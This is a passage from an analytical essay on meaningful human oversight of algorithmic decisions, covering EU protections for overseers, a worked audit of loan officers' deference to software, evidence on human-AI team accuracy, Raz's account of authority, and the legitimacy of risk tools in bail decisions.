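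The protection may still be hard to use. Suppose a platform declines to renew the contract of an overseer who restored many suspended accounts, and gives budget cuts as the reason. The overseer would have to show that the overrides led to this decision. Article 23 makes this easier for platform workers who lose their work after exercising their rights, because once they establish facts that suggest retaliation, the company has to prove that it had another reason. The directive has no such rule for overseers. Its protection is also limited to platforms, so it does not help a bank's loan officer or a hospital's radiologist.

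Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can take late states to court, where they risk fines. Until a state passes its law, an overseer at a private company there generally cannot rely on the directive, because a directive binds states and needs national law to bind employers. It is much too early to know whether protected overseers override more decisions, or choose better which ones to override.

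### Contestability for operators

Information and protection depend on each other. Building on this point in *Design for operator contestability*, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) argue that if operators are to be accountable for decisions, designers have a duty to make sure they can contest a system's output. Operators then need access to the relevant reasons, which defeaters can provide, and the authority and mental capacity to act on those reasons. For example, an officer who receives a warning may lack the authority to change the outcome, or may lack the capacity to act on the warning because forty arrive every hour.

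Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations. Officers receive a useful warning about 50 of them, have time to look into 30 of those, and feel safe enough to override 15. If the vendor improved the warnings to cover all 100 and nothing else changed, the officers would correct 30. The bank could also reach 30 with the old warnings by making every officer feel safe enough to override. With both improvements, the officers would correct 60. A trial of a single measure may therefore find only a modest effect because the other conditions are missing.

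In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that human control requires more than the power to change individual decisions. Their tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people, rules and software to respond to the reasons of those involved. Their tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Suppose doctors keep reporting that prescriptions for pets distort an opioid score, and they win every individual dispute, but the vendor never corrects the score. The system fails the tracking condition even though the doctors can contest its outputs.

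Pozzi and Santoni de Sio include patients among the people whose reasons count, and warn that inviting people to participate can become a subtle form of exploitation if nobody acts on their contributions. Their condition is harder to apply when reasons conflict. For example, a doctor may want the score to allow more pain relief while a regulator wants it to prevent more overdoses, and a system cannot fully satisfy both.

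### Auditing a lending office

A hypothetical lending office can show what these ideas would mean for an auditor. Ten loan officers each decide 30 applications a day, and software recommends approval or refusal. An officer who disagrees with a recommendation must write a justification, which managers consider in the officer's annual review.

The auditor first checks the formal safeguards: whether a named officer signed each decision and could override the software, and whether everyone completed the training. The log for a month of 20 working days contains 6,000 signed decisions and 120 overrides. All ten officers have training certificates, so the office passes.

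An auditor using a procedural account of autonomy would also check whether the officers formed their own view, whether they know how they came to trust the software, and whether they would still accept that trust after seeing its mistakes. An auditor using a substantive account would check all of this, and also whether the officers could judge these applications correctly without help, whether their overrides take effect, and what happens to officers who override the software.

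To find out, the auditor prepares 600 test files from closed cases. Experienced lenders who have not seen the software's output agree on the right decision for each one. The software's recommendation is wrong in half of the files and right in the other half. The auditor divides the files at random into three sets, so that the officers assess some without a recommendation, some under the normal rules, and some with a recommendation but without having to justify overrides or worry about their reviews. This costs each officer two working days. Suppose they get these results:

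| Conditions | Correct decisions when the software was wrong | Correct decisions when the software was right |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 80 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Normal rules | 45 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Recommendation, but no penalty for overriding | 70 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

When the software was wrong, the officers' score fell from 80 to 45 once they saw its recommendation. Most of that loss disappeared without the penalty for disagreeing, so the penalty is the main problem in this office, and more training would not solve it. The remaining gap of 10 could be due to chance, to officers who did not check the file, or to officers who checked it and still trusted the software more. The auditor could learn more by recording which documents the officers opened. Officers also made 20 mistakes without any recommendation, which suggests that some of them lack skill or information.

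How much this matters to applicants depends on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong about 10 percent of real applications, the officers are right in 90 percent of cases (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45). The office would do just as well by following every recommendation. Without the penalty, the officers would be right in 90.7 percent of cases, a difference too small for a test of this size to confirm.

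The auditor then shows the officers their results. Some may say they knew they were following the software and, given its record, would choose to do so again. On a procedural account, these officers may well be autonomous. Others may be dismayed to learn how many correct judgments they gave up, which suggests they never endorsed the way they were working. On a substantive account, even the contented officers may lack autonomy if the penalty makes it unsafe for them to disagree.

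A single audit gives the office a reason to improve, but regular audits also give it a reason to manipulate the measurements.

| Question | Indicator | How the office could game it |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal safeguards* | | |
| Did a person approve the decision? | Share of decisions with a signature | Make officers click before the next file opens |
| Did that person have time to review it? | Minutes each file stays open | Leave files open during other work |
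| Can officers override the software? | Override rate | Set a quota, which officers fill with trivial cases |
| *Added by a procedural account* | | |
| Did the officer form a view? | Judgments recorded before the recommendation appears | Enter the decision that the software will probably recommend |
| Does trust respond to mistakes? | Change in reliance after officers receive error reports | Report only a favorable selection of errors |
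| *Added by a substantive account* | | |
| Can officers judge a file? | Accuracy on test files without a recommendation | Leak the files, or test only the best officers |
| Can they disagree safely? | Reviews and contract renewals of frequent overriders, compared with equally accurate colleagues | Punish them informally, for example with worse shifts |
| Do their reasons have any effect? | Share of overrides that stand, and corrections made after repeated complaints | Accept overrides on small loans only, or make cosmetic corrections |

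Some of these indicators are harder to game than others. An officer can raise the override rate by disagreeing at random, but that would lower their accuracy on test files where the software is right. An auditor can detect both blind agreement and blind disagreement by hiding test files with right and wrong recommendations among ordinary applications. The test files need to look real, and the office must not know in advance which ones they are.

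Informal punishment is the hardest to detect. With only ten officers, the auditor could not tell whether two who often overrode the software got the worst shifts because of their overrides or by coincidence. The auditor could interview all ten in confidence, but officers who fear reprisals for disagreeing with software may also be afraid to talk about their managers.

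## Deference to a system that is more accurate

The hypothetical lending office would have done just as well under its normal rules by following every recommendation. If the system were more accurate, the office would do better by always following it. Independent judgment can then look like a privilege for operators that harms other people. A hospital that spends money on helping doctors disagree with such software may end up with more wrong diagnoses.

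Microsoft's results for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in Science in October, suggest how large the difference in accuracy can be. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. It was tested on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 more typical emergency cases. On the hard cases, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On the emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that MAI-DxO's tests would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians'.

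Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9 percent of the hard cases correctly, and coordinating several agents added about four percentage points, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. A hospital could therefore face this challenge without buying Microsoft's product.

No patients took part in the study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the test, describes a "Gatekeeper", a language model that holds the case file and reveals findings on request. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that this model may make up an answer if the file lacks one. Real patients hesitate and forget things, and a doctor in the room may notice something that nobody wrote down. Human clinicians had also compiled the files, so MAI-DxO worked from findings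 they had already thought worth recording.

The emergency cases covered only patients whom the hospital had admitted and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the files corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so the other files may contain mistakes too. Specialists or teams usually handle the hard cases, whereas the study tested generalists working alone. The emergency comparison is closer to ordinary work, and its omissions would have to have a very large effect to close the gap of 33 points. However, the study measured only diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis does not guarantee safe treatment. Microsoft plans a further study with patients at a Boston hospital.

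### What people add to a better system

A hospital that adopted such a system would probably keep a doctor in charge, so it would need to know how well the two perform together. The broadest recent evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents update the analysis as new experiments appear. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result for a person with AI would be at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

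The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while people and AI creating content together tended to gain. In one decision task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time.

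Results vary widely between experiments, and the shortfall in the 2026 analysis shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, and the higher of two scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. Even so, on this evidence employers have little reason to assume that adding an operator improves the accuracy of a system that already outperforms the operator.

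How people and AI share the work may matter. In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better, relative to whichever of the two was better alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. This is compatible with the tests in which explanations did little to help people reject wrong outputs, because an explanation that makes people accept more of an AI's outputs, including the wrong ones, can still raise their average score if the AI is usually right.

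### When overriding helps

An operator can improve on a more accurate system, but only by choosing well when to override it. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a system is right in 90 percent of cases and an operator in 80 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the operator is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the system is. Only the system is right in 18 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the operator is right in 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8). They therefore disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the operator is right in about 31 percent of those disagreements.

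An operator who always defers to the system is right 90 percent of the time. This rises to 94 percent if the operator overrides the system only when they are right and it is wrong, and catches half of those cases. To do this, the operator needs some sign of when to trust their own view. They might be reliably more confident when they are right, or they might have a defeater, a fact that undermines the system's output, such as knowing that a patient's opioid prescriptions were for a dog.

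False overrides, in which the operator rejects a correct recommendation, quickly cancel the gain from good ones. In every 100 cases, the operator has 8 chances to correct the system and 18 chances to replace its right answer with a wrong one. An operator who overrides half of the disagreements at random makes 4 good overrides and 9 false ones, and ends up with 85 percent accuracy. An operator who makes 4 good overrides and 4 false ones is no more accurate than one who always defers.

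Shared errors reduce the gain further. A radiologist and a system may both struggle with faint nodules, for example, so they often miss the same ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the operator errs in 20 percent of cases, the system errs in 10 percent, and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong in 5.6 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent if the errors were uncorrelated. The operator is right when the system is wrong in only 4.4 percent of all cases, instead of 8 percent. The table shows the number of correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

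| What the operator does | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows their own judgment | 800 | 800 |
| Always defers | 900 | 900 |
| Makes half of the possible good overrides and no false ones | 940 | 922 |
| Makes half of the possible good overrides and 40 false ones | 900 | 882 |

At a correlation of two-thirds, this operator would be wrong whenever the system was, so overriding the system could never correct an error. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that once errors overlap enough, no rule for combining two partners' answers and stated confidence can be more accurate than the better partner alone. Their argument does not cover discussions in which the partners come up with a new answer.

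These figures count all mistakes equally, but some are much worse than others. Suppose the software calls a nodule benign, the radiologist disagrees, and radiologists are right in 31 percent of such disagreements. The software is probably right, but the radiologist should still order a follow-up scan if missing a cancer is more than 2.25 (18/8) times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The radiologist can therefore accept that the software is more accurate and still decide not to discharge the patient.

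### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an influential answer to the question of when people should let someone else's judgment replace their own. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts it with the view of Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz thought that people could have good reason to accept an authority because of the service it provides. His service conception, which he revisits in *The Problem of Authority*, makes three main claims:

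1. An authority's directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
2. Normally, a directive binds people if they would act better on those reasons by trying to follow it than by relying on their own judgment.
3. A binding directive replaces people's own weighing of those reasons. They should not treat it as one more consideration to add to the balance.

Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but many people would still think it more important to make their own choice.

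A doctor's reasons for a diagnosis come mainly from the patient's interests. If software identifies illnesses more accurately than the doctor, following it may serve those interests better, so the second claim seems to support deference. The independence condition gives the doctor little reason not to defer, because a patient with pneumonia needs the right diagnosis more than the doctor needs to have reached it alone. The condition gives much more protection to the patient's own choices, such as whether to accept a risky operation.

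The radiologist who discharged the patient with the spiculated nodule is a harder case. If the label already reflected the spiculated edges, the third claim suggests that the radiologist should not count them again. But the software may not have had the patient's smoking history, in which case its label did not reflect all the reasons that applied. A hospital could solve this by giving the software the whole record, or by limiting its authority to what is visible on the scan.

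The worked example both supports and limits the third claim. An operator who overrides half of the disagreements at random does worse than one who always defers, so replacing one's own judgment with the system's can be better than combining the two. Yet an operator who can tell when the system is wrong does better than either. A defender of Raz could reply that this operator is recognizing the limits of the system's authority, which does not require reconsidering every case. A loan officer who knows that a score is unreliable for gig workers can ignore it for them and follow it for everyone else. A hunch about an ordinary applicant would not justify an exception unless the officer's hunches had a good record.

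### An authority or an expert source

Raz's account is about people and institutions that give directives. They impose duties by expressing an intention to do so, and it is doubtful that diagnostic software has such intentions. If a hospital orders its radiologists to follow the software on small nodules, their duty comes from the hospital. The software supplies evidence, much as a thermometer does. The hospital has to show that following the software would help radiologists treat patients better.

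An epistemic authority is someone whose word gives others reason to believe something. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that AI systems can have this role. Some are better placed than their users to know about particular subjects, much as experts are better placed than laypeople. They are also often opaque to non-experts, as human authorities can be. The paper treats the apparent authority of existing AI systems as a reason to reject accounts on which only something with beliefs can be an epistemic authority. A critic could reply that people also trust a reliable map to show where a road goes, without regarding the map as an authority.

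The debate also concerns what users should do with their own evidence. On a view the paper calls AI preemptionism, a system's output should replace that evidence, as a directive does in Raz's account. The main support for this view is the track-record argument, according to which people form more accurate beliefs by adopting the judgments of a more reliable source. The alternative is to treat the output as strong expert evidence and weigh it alongside everything else. A radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 70 percent might then lower it to 19 percent after seeing a "benign" label, as in the earlier calculation. A preemptionist would base the figure only on how often such labels are correct.

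In principle, a person who weighs the evidence correctly can't do worse by using all of it than by using part of it. The case for preemption is that people often weigh evidence badly, as the results for human-AI combinations suggest. This is a good reason to follow a system in routine cases but a weak reason to ignore clear evidence that something has gone wrong. The expert-source view therefore fits operators better, and it also treats the duty to follow a system as coming from the institution that imposes it.

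Both views depend on an accurate track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* points out that AI systems can improve much faster than human experts, who need years to build expertise. Last year's results may therefore understate how good the system is now, or describe a version that the vendor has since replaced. A hospital with a policy of deference has to retest that policy after major updates.

### Policies of deference

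Under a procedural account, an operator who reflects and then adopts a policy of deferring to the system can still be autonomous, like the loan officer who decided to follow the credit score after studying a year of defaults. The operator must remain able to drop the policy but need not be able to judge cases unaided, because someone else could monitor the system and report when it starts to fail.

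A substantive account that requires competence is more demanding, because the operator must still be able to judge when the policy of deference fails. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the software's accuracy on its images falls from 90 to 60 percent, while an experienced radiologist remains right 80 percent of the time. The radiologist may notice that the labels no longer match the images and stop following them. A trainee who has never read a scan alone would have to wait for a report of the problem, and until then 40 percent of the labels would be wrong. Accounts that emphasize standing would also require the hospital to let the radiologist abandon the policy.

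*Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) treats autonomy in forming beliefs as a matter of degree. Both working things out for oneself and trusting others for good reasons contribute to it. In the paper's example, a nine-year-old who uses the writing assistant Grammarly has minimal autonomy, while a professional editor who uses it keeps a high degree. The radiologist and the trainee could differ in the same way while following the same policy. Bracker and van Woudenberg also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people who have come to depend on the system believe they are still competent. A doctor who says they could always take over should therefore test this from time to time.

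Deferring under such a policy differs from automation bias if the operator's trust matches the system's record and the operator responds to signs that the system has failed. The difference would show only when the system made a mistake that the operator had the means to recognize.

### Who bears the cost

Accuracy may not be the only reason to value an operator's judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators in high-stakes settings have a duty to exercise moral judgment. They draw on the argument that autonomous weapons cannot appreciate the value of the lives they end, so delegating killing to them disrespects human dignity. A person who merely approves a machine's recommendation does not restore that respect. Operators must be able to justify their actions with reasons about the particular case, not just by appealing to the system's general reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues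 also suggest that an error from biased deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

This argument does not support every override. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that human intervention might even be undesirable where deference is rational because people cannot match or check the system. The argument also fits the decision to strike a target, which involves a judgment about whose lives to risk, better than it fits the diagnosis of a nodule as malignant, which is a question of fact. For the diagnosis, "the software is right more often than I am about nodules like yours" can be a good reason to give a patient.

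Patients can also object that they should not have to bear the risks of the doctor's autonomy. In the worked example, a doctor who always relies on their own judgment makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than one who always defers. Doctors may find their work more meaningful when they make up their own minds, but that does not entitle them to expose patients to a greater risk of misdiagnosis.

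The appeal to dignity partly avoids this objection because it concerns respect for the patient. But a patient may feel more respected by a doctor who uses the most accurate method available. Another may accept a somewhat higher risk of error to have a doctor judge the case personally, and a hospital could offer that choice if it explained the difference in accuracy. Defendants and benefit claimants usually cannot choose how an official decides, and the official's duty to give them reasons may limit how far the official can defer to a system, even a more accurate one.

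Asking patients to accept some risk is easier to justify when it protects other patients. If doctors never diagnose anyone without software, they may be unable to help when it fails. But hospitals should first try ways of preserving skill that put nobody at extra risk, such as practice on old cases.

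## What each account implies for legitimacy

Some patients may be able to choose between a doctor's own judgment and a more accurate system, but defendants cannot choose how a court decides whether to jail them before trial. Suppose a defendant missed two earlier hearings, so a risk tool rates them as likely to miss the trial. A letter in the file shows that the defendant was in hospital on both dates, but the tool counts only the absences. The judge orders detention. Establishing whether the judge acted autonomously would not settle whether anyone had the right to detain the defendant on this basis.

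### Three questions about power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what ends a power serves, how its holders use it, and who holds it. In the bail case, the "what" question is whether detention serves a good purpose, such as making sure trials take place. The "how" question is whether the rules are clear, the evidence is relevant, similar cases are treated similarly, and there is a chance to appeal. The "who" question is whether the people who decide have the right to do so.

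Lazar uses "legitimacy" for a good answer to the "how" question and "authority" for a good answer to the "who" question. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow the three questions but use "legitimacy" for "who" alone. If legitimacy means that holding and using power over others is morally permissible, it depends on the answers to both the "who" and "how" questions. The detention could be illegitimate because the wrong people decided on it, or because a judge entitled to decide did so in an unacceptable way.

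Good results do not show that whoever holds a power should hold it. In Stone and Mittelstadt's example, you are an excellent investor and your friend is an impulsive spender. You would manage your friend's money better, but that does not entitle you to take it over. The same applies to public services. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomised trial in which child protection workers received algorithmic support and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. That is a strong reason to want such a tool, but a family could still ask who gave the agency permission to score them.

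The friend example is less helpful for bail because your friend already has the right to decide about their own money, whereas nobody proposes that defendants decide on their own detention. Someone else must hold that power, and accuracy is a good reason for legislators to give it to one body rather than another. Good performance has an even larger role in Joseph Raz's account of authority. But somebody still has to confer the power, so a vendor doesn't gain the right to detain people just by predicting missed trials better than any judge.

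Public acceptance does not give anyone the right to decide either. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people who call a use of facial recognition illegitimate are making a claim about the practice, not about what others think of it. They also warn that people become reluctant to re-examine institutions they deal with every day. A court that has used risk scores for ten years may receive few complaints partly because people are used to the scores.

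Stone and Mittelstadt assume that legitimate powers, such as an employer's legal power to hire, remain legitimate when exercised with software, so not every use of software needs a new justification. They are concerned with new or changed power, such as the influence over detention that COMPAS gave the company that made it. Lazar adds that this influence is unusually concentrated. An individual could once affect bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts, but the company's head could do so by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

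### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Consent is the most familiar way to make power over someone permissible. It must be informed, and the person must have a reasonable alternative to giving it. Stone and Mittelstadt find that consent to automated systems often meets neither condition. People may not know that a system is assessing them, and many would not understand it well enough even with a good explanation. They may also have no alternative, because there is only one provider, every provider uses such systems, or the one that doesn't is too far away. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, they would be the most likely to face illegitimate systems.

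A defendant's signed agreement to a risk assessment does not justify the assessment if refusing means staying in jail. Consent is a better justification when a patient can decline AI-assisted reading of a scan and still get a prompt diagnosis. In the published version of their paper, Stone and Mittelstadt accept that consent can make some automated systems legitimate.

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate if its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, even if not everyone has actually agreed to it. The constitution's defenders must be able to justify those essentials with public reasons, which draw on shared beliefs and uncontroversial science and do not depend on one religion or moral outlook. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons can settle the detailed choices that go into a decision system. Rawls himself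 meant public reasons mainly for basic rights and institutions.

The threshold for calling a defendant "high risk" is a choice of this kind. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 defendants would miss their trial if released. With a low threshold, the tool flags 300 people, including 120 of those 160. With a high threshold, it flags 150, including 80 of them. If judges detain everyone the tool flags, then under the low threshold they prevent 40 more missed trials and jail 110 more people who would have turned up. Reasonable people can agree on these numbers and on the equal worth of everyone involved, yet still disagree about which threshold to use.

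Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reasons may be enough where decision subjects share many beliefs, as in some professional settings. This exception would apply more readily to software that assesses radiologists than to software that assesses their patients. Radiologists may agree on how to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary scan, but the patients who bear the consequences may not.

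Democratic authorisation can justify power despite such disagreement, because it requires citizens to have equal influence over the decision, not to reach the same conclusion. Stone and Mittelstadt consider it the most promising of the three approaches and answer three objections to it. Millions of people cannot vote on every system, but they can elect representatives, hold them to their promises and challenge their decisions. Citizens lack technical expertise, but they need not make technical decisions, just as legislators authorise insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate without setting anyone's premium. Finally, rich people have more political influence than poor people, which makes authorisation less legitimate but not always worthless.

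For bail, legislators could decide whether courts may use risk tools, what the tools may predict, which data they may use and how defendants can appeal. Leaving the rest to experts is a problem because a threshold looks technical but determines who goes to jail. If the law requires only that a tool be "accurate", the vendor still chooses between 110 unnecessary detentions and 40 missed trials. Legislators or a public body would have to make that choice openly.

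A fair procedure inside a company cannot replace this authorisation. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, can improve how a company moderates speech without showing why it should hold that power. Similarly, a vendor with an excellent complaints department may still have no right to decide who is detained.

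### Testing the accounts on the bail decision

On a formal view, the detention is legitimate if an authorised person ordered it, followed the rules and could have decided otherwise. The judge holds office under the law, considered the score as the law allows and could have released the defendant. This view is practical because everyone can find out which orders are valid, and an order remains valid even if the judge was tired.

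Neither account of autonomy is itself a theory of legitimacy. To draw conclusions about the detention from them, one needs the further premise that the law gives this power to judges so that a person will assess each defendant. If so, a procedural theorist can object when the judge signs without reflecting. A substantive theorist can go further:

1. The law gives judges power over detention so that a person will assess each defendant.
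2. Judges can do this only if they have the information, skill, time and security to disagree with the score.
3. If they lack these, the outcome depends mainly on the people who chose what the tool predicts, which data it uses and where "high risk" begins.
4. Those people therefore have power over defendants.
5. The judge's authority does not justify their power, so it needs a justification of its own.

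A court could test the third step without examining anyone's thoughts. Suppose a vendor lowers its threshold for high risk, which moves 100 defendants from medium to high risk. If judges would have detained 20 of them under the old label but detain 85 under the new one, the vendor's change has put 65 more people in jail. If judges detain only 25 under the new label, they still control most of the outcome.

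This test also shows that a person can be autonomous while someone else has power over the outcome. A judge who has studied the tool's record and decided to follow it may be autonomous on a procedural account. But under the vendor's new threshold, that judge would jail just as many people as one who had never thought about whether to follow the tool. The judge's reflection does not give the vendor a right to that influence, and the law may not allow judges to hand over their discretion.

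| What the judge does | Formal view | Procedural account | Substantive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the letter, questions the defendant and detains them for another good reason | Legitimate | No objection | No objection, if the judge has the skill and could safely have ordered release |
| Signs without opening the file | Legitimate, unless the rules require reading it | The judge did not reflect | The judge did not use any ability to assess the case |
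| Follows the score as a considered policy | Legitimate, if the law permits such a policy | No objection, if the judge remains able to revise the policy | Objectionable if the judge could not recognise that the score had failed here |
| Thinks the score is wrong but fears the consequences of ignoring it | Legitimate | Objectionable if the fear amounts to coercion or the judge feels alienated from this motive | The judge lacks the standing to disagree |

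Under the substantive argument, some decisions by poorly supported operators can still be legitimate. Legislators could authorise the tool, including its threshold, and have the judge check only that the clerk entered the right data. This would take power from the judge, but with public permission. Such a law might still be unjust, and it would need to give the defendant some other way to present the hospital letter. The argument is strongest against a court that justifies a tool by citing the judge's discretion while making that discretion unusable.

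One bad decision is also different from a bad arrangement. A legal system has to tolerate some careless judges, and usually deals with them through appeals. But if every judge has three minutes per defendant, an appeal against one order doesn't fix the cause. The formal view is a reasonable guide to whether an order is legally valid until overturned, but the substantive view is a better guide to whether a court should keep using the tool this way.

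### Reasons about the defendant's own case

Even a judge with enough time may have only the tool's track record to offer as a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this is not enough in high-stakes decisions, because operators owe the people affected first-order reasons. These bear directly on whether the action is right in the particular case, as "You missed two hearings and gave no explanation" does. "The tool is usually right" is a second-order reason, because it concerns the reliability of a source.

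The duty is based on the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, because giving first-order reasons shows concern for the defendant as an individual. Jovchevski and colleagues allow operators to follow the recommendation, provided they have critically reflected on the decision.

All evidence about the future is general. A judge who says that people with two missed hearings often miss a third is also relying on a pattern in other people's behaviour. But the judge can ask whether the pattern fits this defendant, and the hospital letter suggests that it does not. Defendants can answer reasons about themselves with a letter or a witness, but they can do very little to answer the statement that a tool was right about most other people.

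A track record is also harder to establish for bail than for medicine. Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. But researchers can test treatments in trials, patients often have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients largely want the same thing. These conditions are often missing when officials predict behaviour, and in bail decisions nobody finds out which detentions were unnecessary.

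Perhaps the court, and not the individual judge, owes the defendant these reasons. Institutions last longer than their employees and can keep records, hear appeals and correct a tool for everyone. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, develops a general case for relying on institutional design. Democracies earn trust partly by building in distrust, for example through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Laux applies the same idea to human overseers, who may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes six principles:

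- **Justification:** institutions justify using a system and show that its overseers are competent.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on the firms they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so that one person's error or bad motive matters less.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body holds all the power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal, and careless overseers may be liable.
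- **Transparency:** institutions publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

These measures would give the defendant protection that does not depend on one judge's character, but they can conflict with one another. Laux notes that auditors may not gain expertise if they are rotated, and that groups can amplify their members' errors. People can also agree more easily on whether an overseer prevents injuries than on whether one makes decisions fairer.

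Institutions are well placed to explain a system as a whole. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use in administrative action, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The file would let outsiders see how a decision was made and who is responsible for it, which they need to know to review the decision meaningfully.

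Lazar thinks officials owe such explanations first to the political community, because they exercise power in its name. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables by lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, neither of you can show that the constable has any authority, so the town has failed to confer it. Citizens likewise need to be able to trace a risk score to someone they authorised. An explanation of the whole system may be enough when the stakes for each individual are low, but it is not enough for detention.

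Abiri suggests that, where nobody can explain each output, institutions can publish the principles a system follows, send short letters of reasons after serious decisions and offer a second review. A letter helps only if it gives the reasons that led to the decision. A judge could sign without reading anything, and the court could then use a language model to write a fluent paragraph about the missed hearings.

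The duty to give reasons can therefore belong to the court, but the court can't fulfil it unless somebody examines the case. A second official, rather than the first judge, could do this by checking every high-risk rating against the file before detention begins. An appeal three weeks later would be a poor substitute, because the defendant might already have lost a job or a home.

### Reflective endorsement and contested values

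A defendant is also one of the citizens in whose name the court acts. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a liberal tradition in which political power is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse its principles on reflection. Their endorsement matters because citizens hold different values and no official has the authority to rank those values for everyone. The tradition therefore opposes the kind of perfectionism in which the state promotes a way of life as good for people whether or not they accept it.

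On this view, the judge's autonomy is less fundamental than that of the people subject to the court. The judge's autonomy matters indirectly, because citizens may endorse pretrial detention only on the understanding that a competent person looks at each case. If the court keeps the scoring secret, citizens cannot reflect on the arrangement they live under.

Psychologists have found that people often misunderstand their own motives. Christman defends a theory based on reflection against this possible objection by separating two kinds of authority to speak for oneself. One comes from knowing oneself best. The other is a moral entitlement to state one's own commitments, which people keep even when they are wrong about themselves. For example, a tool may predict better than a defendant whether the defendant will come to court, and the court need not believe the defendant's own forecast. The defendant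 is still entitled to say whether they would rather accept a curfew than go to jail.

Substantive accounts of autonomy seem to fit badly with this tradition. If only people with certain values or a certain view of themselves count as autonomous, the state could disregard everyone else's endorsement. It would then use a contested ideal of character to decide whose endorsement matters.

The worry is much weaker for a professional role, as it was for radiologists, who must be able to read scans. Citizens with very different values can accept that anyone with a judge's power over them must know the law, be impartial and give reasons. A judge who fails these requirements loses the right to decide bail cases but keeps the right to vote and to run their own life.

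Professional standards can still include contested values. Almost everyone can accept that benefits caseworkers should be able to read a medical certificate, but whether a good caseworker gives claimants the benefit of the doubt is a political question. An office could present its own answer as a matter of competence. Requiring caseworkers to have a certain level of self-regard would also be intrusive. An employer can avoid most of this difficulty by testing whether caseworkers override wrong recommendations when it is safe to do so. Where the standard itself is in dispute, a public body should set it, for the same reason it should set the threshold for detention.

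### The decision subject's room to contest

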